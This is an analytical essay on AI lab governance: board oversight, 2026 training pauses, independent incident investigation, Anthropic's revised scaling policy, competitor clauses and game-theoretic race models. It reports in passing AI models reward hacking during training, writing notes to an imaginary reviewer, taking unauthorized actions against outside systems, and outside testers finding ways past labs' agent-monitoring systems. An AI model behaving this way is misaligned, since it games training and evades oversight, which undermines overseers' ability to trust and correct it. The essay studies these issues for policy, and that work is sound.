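Even an accurate warning helps only if the person reviewing it takes it seriously. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic is now making flags harder to dismiss.

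### The OpenAI board in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power over its chief executive as a board can have. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days, OpenAI had announced his return, and three of the four were leaving the board.

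OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees work for his replacement. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and the offer was credible because Microsoft had the computing capacity and the rights to OpenAI's technology. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed their letter. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors had explained so little that staff who might have sympathised with them couldn't defend the decision.

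The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce a safety warning. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed it for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later put more emphasis on safety, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

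If Toner is right about that, the board's lack of information was as serious as its lack of support, because directors who learn of a launch afterwards can't delay it, even if the company's rules give them the power to.

Delaying one model is a much smaller step than removing a chief executive, and staff would keep their jobs and their leader, so a board might succeed at it where the 2023 directors failed. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its board's Safety and Security Committee has had the power to halt a release, under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But the committee still relies on the company for test results, and employees who own shares would still lose money from a long delay.

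Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer usually approve a risk report before they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report in advance only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. This gives the Trust a way to get information that doesn't come from management.

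### When labs have held back

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety.

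OpenAI gave slightly inconsistent reasons for the new safeguards. It told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its announcement it listed the attack as one of two developments behind them. The Astra result probably mattered in its own right, since the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to act on it. But much of the work during the pause went into isolating test environments and extending monitoring, the two areas where the attack had exposed weaknesses.

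Staff may have had some influence too. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. A company can't quickly replace the expertise it loses when staff resign, so the prospect of more resignations may persuade executives to act when an email did not.

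OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, 27 days after the company announced the delay. OpenAI had given no release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

The evidence OpenAI gathered on GPT-6 Astra was mostly favourable. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

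That August, by contrast, Anthropic publicly maintained that its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary. On 31 August, however, it disclosed that it had paused some work after its own models' break-ins. It had temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and halted its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

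The same disclosure contains the best evidence that a lab can act on a warning without a public incident. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was reward hacking during training and writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April, after finding that faulty training environments were appearing faster than it could check them, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Anthropic took these steps before the July incidents but published its account only afterwards, when it had a strong incentive to appear careful.

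On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says no incident prompted the decision.

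There is no reason to think a new incident had occurred. But Anthropic chose its "higher standard" after a summer of break-ins and while many of its staff were worried about unreleased models, and either could have influenced the choice. Nobody outside the company can say whether it would have chosen the same standard without them.

The cases suggest that labs do act on internal warnings, at least when a measurement supports the warning and the fix causes fairly little delay, such as three lost days of training. The OpenAI emails described a general weakness without a measurement to support it, and fixing it threatened the release schedule. The longer pauses of 2026 all came after the public knew that models had attacked real companies. These are only a handful of cases, chosen by the companies that reported them, but they are a reason to let outsiders learn about problems sooner.

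### Independent investigation of incidents

METR, the non-profit whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, proposed on 28 July 2026 that AI companies log every incident in which an agent seriously misbehaves and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to its *Updates*. The Decoder reported that METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least to review them thoroughly.

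*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems collect near-misses as well as accidents, so that investigators can study single cases and look for patterns across many. People miss these patterns when each harmless escape makes the next seem routine. A similar system for AI would have plenty to record. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

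Investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fix would remove it. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The most thorough investigation would include retraining a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner.

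Companies have fair reasons to hesitate before giving investigators access. An investigator who can search training data can learn a developer's most valuable secrets, and each additional account gives thieves another way in. METR, for example, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

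Another problem is that a company that supplies confidential information usually wants some control over what is published. Anthropic could redact any part of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change. But readers can't know about a review that a company vetoed. The terms for the Frontier Risk Report were better. METR says the four participating companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

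Payment is a smaller worry, because METR depends far more on being invited back than on financial support from AI companies. It accepts no money from them, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. METR did not need the $400,000 of free use in the Hugging Face investigation to survive, since it raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026.

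*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

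The new money may help with staffing, but the point about authority is harder to answer. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Amodei has compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, who may also lack that protection.

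Outsiders can still be useful without that authority. One METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Both companies built their systems after thinking hard about how a model might evade them, but in each case outsiders found something the company had missed in less than a month of work.

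## Why do labs weaken their own commitments?

A developer that finds its own safety promise too burdensome can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it replaced most of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and dropped the policy's best-known commitment, which was to pause. It argued that a company that stops alone may leave the world in more danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply a milder form of this reasoning in clauses that make their safeguards depend partly on what rivals do.

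### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023, before any other AI company had such a policy. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that a model would need once it had certain dangerous abilities. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the 2023 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

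Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which became broader over time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog, traces the change. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed the company to loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to act. This exception, which appeared in a footnote, made the whole promise conditional on rivals.

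Anthropic also relaxed some smaller requirements around the time they became inconvenient. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days late and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect.

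Each change had a plausible technical reason. Rushing tests makes them worse, for example, and Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks ASL-3 addressed. Other revisions made the policy stricter. But an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a convenient one when the company edits the rules it has to follow. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

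### What version 3.0 changed

The February 2026 rewrite removed the language that implied a pause. It also removed the higher safety levels, which Anthropic had never fully defined. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model became a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

One of the deletions directly concerned alignment. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it removed the threshold. Anthropic had published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway,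 so it was still analysing the risk, but it no longer had to reach a satisfactory answer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic will work towards the second set of measures but doesn't promise to follow them alone. For example, it recommends that developers whose AI systems could sabotage an important organisation from inside make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. Its own plan is to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports. On misalignment, this promise to publish information replaces an earlier promise about what Anthropic would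 build.

The risk reports still constrain Anthropic somewhat. It must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if withdrawing the model would make little difference because of rivals' models. If it cites rivals' models to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

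Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records progress on them. The company finished one goal almost three months early by building an automated system that finds ways past its biological-weapons filters. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic postponed another goal, a study of working on isolated networks, from May to September, and then completed most of it.

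Anthropic had less success with its alignment goal, which it retired on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. It had made interpretability a regular part of its alignment assessments, as planned. But it had not challenged its own alignment arguments as extensively as it had intended, and it had stopped routinely running a new check on its training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic volunteered this explanation, which is reasonable. Still, a company can retire a goal like this without breaking any promise, and Anthropic had not announced a replacement by early December.

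### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Appendix A of the policy contains what remains of the duty to delay. Anthropic calls these its competitor-contingent commitments, and there are three.

| Situation | What triggers the commitment | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
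| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own highly capable models match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

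None of these requires a delay in a close race where even one rival is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe. A duty to delay also needs clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough. The duty that comes with a lead ends when the lead does, so if rivals are three months behind and keep working, Anthropic can stop for about three months.

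The company added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, though it could still decide not to.

The phrase "highly capable" has recently become important. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to run at double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) cites an amended share prospectus in which Anthropic disclosed on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this judgment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

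A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go, and the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress. It is unclear whether the first half of the "in the lead" trigger now applies. That requires a highly capable model to exist or be imminent, and the prospectus did not say which future models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. The second half almost certainly doesn't apply, since Dario Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. (Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, was still the current policy when Zinner wrote.)

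### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If one stops to work on safety while the others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace at the frontier. The company that stopped falls behind and loses its ability to do useful safety research and to influence others. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported a similar argument from Anthropic, which conceded that one company could pause more easily than several but thought this would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going.

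In the same passage of the policy, Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", and it repeated the admission in July. So the company withdrew the promise because it expected a careless rival to overtake it during a pause, not because one already had.

The old policy already allowed for that possibility. Since 2024, Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones. The collective problem is real, but it doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic needed a new policy.

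Anthropic's other reasons fill some of the gap. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. By early 2026, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial might have settled the question, but more powerful models came out before it finished. Some of the safeguards planned for later models also looked impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research institute, had described its highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

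Williams and Freund also mention that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so might have forced it to stop. This is a good argument for measuring danger separately from deciding what to do about it. It is also uncomfortable for Anthropic, because it implies that a company known for caution might have skewed its findings to avoid keeping its word.

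### Does the argument hold?

The argument against pausing alone works only for a lab that is safer than the rivals who would replace it. There is some evidence that Anthropic is, since it scored highest of the 12 companies in the SaferAI comparison of safety frameworks. But its models also took most of the out-of-bounds actions in the UK AISI exercise of July 2026, so the size of the gap is uncertain. And if Anthropic and OpenAI both keep going because each distrusts the other, at least one of them is wrong about being the safer company.

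The lab's influence must also depend on staying at the frontier. Amodei believes that a leading company can start a "race to the top" in which others copy its safety practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. But in a footnote to his November 2026 essay, he concedes that this still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasizes this concession because it means Anthropic could improve other companies' safety practices from second place. The response to the RSP, which Anthropic published in 2023, gives this some support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was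 generally considered the strongest model.

The most doubtful assumption is that the careful lab's progress doesn't speed up everyone else. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 4% with a careful lab in the lead and 6% with a careless one. If the careful lab pauses and loses its lead, the risk rises, and Anthropic's argument seems to hold. But suppose the careful lab's lead also speeds up the whole field, which leaves everyone less time for safety work and adds 2.5 percentage points. Then the risk with the careful lab ahead is 6.5%, and pausing would be slightly safer. The closer the two labs are in safety, the less acceleration it takes to make pausing the safer choice.

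Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so the argument can't be dismissed or relied on heavily. It is strongest against a long pause. A short one has much smaller drawbacks, as Anthropic has since shown by delaying its next pretraining run for at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it needed to (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. It is taking both steps without a matching promise from its rivals.

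### What a withdrawn promise is worth

Many of the complaints about version 3.0 concerned trust. Before the rewrite, people at Anthropic had encouraged others to take a pause seriously. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher there, published a 2023 essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. Holden Karnofsky, who led version 3.0, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He added that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had said in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

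Karnofsky is right about the text. The critics can answer that few people read the qualifications in a company's promises, and that Anthropic benefited from the impression of a stronger commitment when it recruited staff and spoke to governments. Williams and Freund, who are mostly sympathetic, also say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

Critics also question whether Anthropic will keep a commitment that requires a major sacrifice. Anthropic says it was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at a reasonable cost. It kept that part of the promise but withdrew the part that might have forced it to stop. Outsiders therefore have no example of Anthropic keeping such a demanding commitment under the RSP, and one example of it changing the terms beforehand. The same doubt applies to other companies, such as OpenAI with its pledge to withhold further scaling "unilaterally",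 because they face the same temptation and have had less time to give in to it.

Defenders of the change reply that the realistic alternative was worse. Williams and Freund describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little to the existing danger. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, explained why and offered something else. Williams and Freund think this last option was the best. They first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but became more positive as they studied it.

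They count the risk reports as a gain, since these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally and explain why the company decided to proceed, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way at the time. They also count the roadmap, which is more specific than the undefined safety levels it replaced. But they think that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. It can now admit to high risk in a report and defend the release without the scandal that breaking the old promise would have caused. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness, and Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and grades its own progress.

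Williams and Freund were less worried than some people about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to keep it. That makes their defence of the new policy more convincing, since losing a promise matters less if it was unlikely to be kept. It also supports the critics, who complained that the promise had been presented as more reliable than that. As a modest remedy, Anthropic could promise more of what it can do alone. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum level of staff or spending for the roadmap's goals, or requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain level of capability.

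They also argued that a company which blames a collective problem should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei has moved in this direction. In his November essay, Ortutay reported, he called for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. He is asking for a law that would require every developer to do roughly what Anthropic stopped promising to do by itself. That is consistent with Anthropic's argument, but for now the public has neither the promise nor the law. Some people doubt that such appeals are sincere. When Anthropic proposed in June a global mechanism for slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The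 six-week delay is some evidence against that.

### Competitor clauses at other labs

OpenAI added its competitor clause to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards from a high starting level after a rival's careless release, whereas Appendix A starts Anthropic at a lower level and requires it to strengthen its safeguards if it has a clear lead or its rivals are all careful. OpenAI's version is stricter in one way, because OpenAI has to announce any reduction and stay more protective than the rival.

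Google DeepMind was vaguer in its 2025 framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It didn't say how it would judge that others had done too little, and it set no limit on how far it might then relax its own safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework had a similar effect without naming competitors. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model is less likely to do that if someone else has already released a similar one.

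These clauses become a problem when several labs have them, though each looks sensible by itself, since a safeguard achieves less if the same danger is available elsewhere. Imagine three labs that each test a new model for ten weeks before release. Lab A has a clause like OpenAI's, which lets it test for less time as long as it still tests for longer than the rival it cites. Lab B has a clause like Google DeepMind's, which sets no lower limit, and Lab C has promised nothing.

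| Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs test for ten weeks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C cuts its testing to meet a customer's deadline | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| A announces a cut, staying one week above C | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| B decides that its rivals no longer match it, and cuts further | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| A cuts again, staying one week above B | 6 | 5 | 6 |

C acted only once, and after that A and B cut their testing in response to each other. A now tests for no longer than C did when A first used C as its excuse, yet A and B have both kept to the terms of their promises. Requiring A to be open even made things worse, because A's announcement gave B the evidence it needed to justify its own cut. A would also have to find that its cuts didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it could argue each time that the cut was small and that a less tested model was already on the market.

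No one has shown that real labs have gone through such a sequence, and a clause that permits a cut doesn't require one. In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or training when a rival's conduct might have given them an excuse not to. The third commitment in Anthropic's appendix can also strengthen safeguards, since it requires the company to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar. But the pressure to strengthen safeguards is weaker than the pressure to relax them, because one careless release is enough to loosen a clause like A's, while Anthropic's duty to wait to match its rivals begins only when all of them are careful.

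A fixed minimum would limit how far a lab can weaken its commitment. If A had promised never to test for less than eight weeks, C's behaviour could have shortened A's testing by two weeks at most. Anthropic has set such a minimum for chemical and biological weapons, promising to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its competitors do. For misalignment, its only promise that doesn't depend on its rivals is to keep reporting on the risk.

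## Why does one lab's restraint not stop a rival?

Suppose a lab keeps its promise, finds a serious fault in its new model and spends a year fixing it. A rival's model still has whatever faults it had before, because each model's alignment depends on how its own developer trained it. The year of work makes the public safer from the rival's model only if the rival copies the method or slows down too, or if the first lab uses the time to protect people from other companies' models.

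### The price of a safer model

The first lab can publish its method, but the rival has to choose to use it. Developers readily adopt methods that also improve their products. Training models to follow instructions improved the product, and every large developer now does it.

Monitoring is harder to sell. It needs extra computing (roughly 20% at OpenAI), so a company with a fixed supply of chips could run about 17% fewer agents. Its customers would notice a slower or more expensive service, but they couldn't easily tell that the agents were safer.

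Safety testing slows a developer down. This delay is often called the alignment tax, a term Tan (2025) uses in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm would fall on other people.

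### A race between two teams

The best-known model of this problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

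A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so

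leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The leader's skill and lead are the same in both cases, but it takes fewer precautions in the second because losing matters more to its rival.

If the leader refuses to compromise and chooses full safety, then with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the second team wins at a safety level just under 0.7. The leader's restraint still lowers the chance of disaster from 70% to about 30%.

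That result depends on there being only two teams. If a third team is 0.1 behind the second and the leader drops back, the second team has a lead of only 0.1 to protect, so it sets its safety at 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their rules. A lab thinking of giving up its lead should therefore consider how close the teams behind it are to each other, as well as to it.

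### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the overall risk when each team's capability is random, somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more and skimping on safety gains less. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
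| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race usually increases the danger, because the leader is then more likely to have a rival close behind. More surprisingly, information about rivals also increases the danger. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a definite reason to cut its precautions, but without any information about its rivals, it can't tell whether cutting them would change the outcome of the race.

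An exception is that adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When skill matters a great deal, extra teams make this less likely. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

The model is limited because each team chooses its safety level once and cannot see a rival slow down and then adjust its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

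### When nobody is reckless

One lab's restraint can fail to stop another lab even when the two aren't racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can act alone. Each person estimates the value of acting, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person may therefore act even if everyone else holds back, and the whole group lives with the result.

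Suppose releasing a model has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer releases the model only if its error is greater than +1, which has a 16% chance of happening. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is about 42%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 58%.

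All five labs in this example want the best outcome, and their errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. If one of them promises never to release such a model and keeps its word, there is still a 50% chance that at least one of the other four releases it, eight percentage points lower than without the promise. Real developers also have money at stake. If that raises every estimate by 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five releases the model rises to 84%.

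People who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding a more favourable estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each member of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1, if the true values of such decisions vary about as much as the errors do. The chance of a harmful release would fall to about 11% if all five developers in the example used that threshold, but only to 51% if just one did.

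The same arithmetic applies to a joint pause, because any one developer can break it. If a pause has a true value of +1 and each of five developers estimates its value independently, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly concludes that the pause is harmful and continues its work.

These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all five rely on similar tests, they will tend to make the same errors. The number of developers then matters less, but all five are more likely to be wrong at once.

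*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to the idea more broadly, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. This is a fair point about most decisions, since much progress has come from people who ignored a consensus, but it is weaker when an action can't be undone. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was doing harm. Whether or not they were right, governments could not make the information secret again.

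### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Tan, a finance researcher, argues that when a possible disaster would hit every competitor equally, developers do not become more careful as the disaster gets bigger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first lab to deploy a powerful AI gains 10 if there is no catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe in which each lab loses 100. A lab that deploys first can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23. If it waits, its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, and it can expect −30. Deploying is better by 7, although both labs would prefer that nobody deployed. If each lab would lose 1,000 instead, deploying is still better by 7 (−293 compared with −300), because the lab faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it deploys or waits.

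Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms that divide fixed resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

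The cancellation holds only if waiting doesn't change what the rival does. In the example, suppose that when one lab waits, there is some chance the other waits too. When the catastrophe costs 100, waiting becomes the better choice once that chance is above 23%. When it costs 1,000, a chance of just over 2% is enough. So a larger catastrophe gives a lab more reason to wait if the lab has even a little influence over its rivals.

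Tan assumes that two players are already racing and that the winner takes almost everything. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to race. In that model, the players can cooperate stably if the expected harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence. As in the 2013 model, winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. If that advantage is 0.2, a country that loses safely still gets 0.8, so taking more than a 20% risk of disaster isn't worthwhile even if it guarantees victory. Much of the disagreement between these papers is about how bad it is to finish second.

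### Whether rivals slow down too

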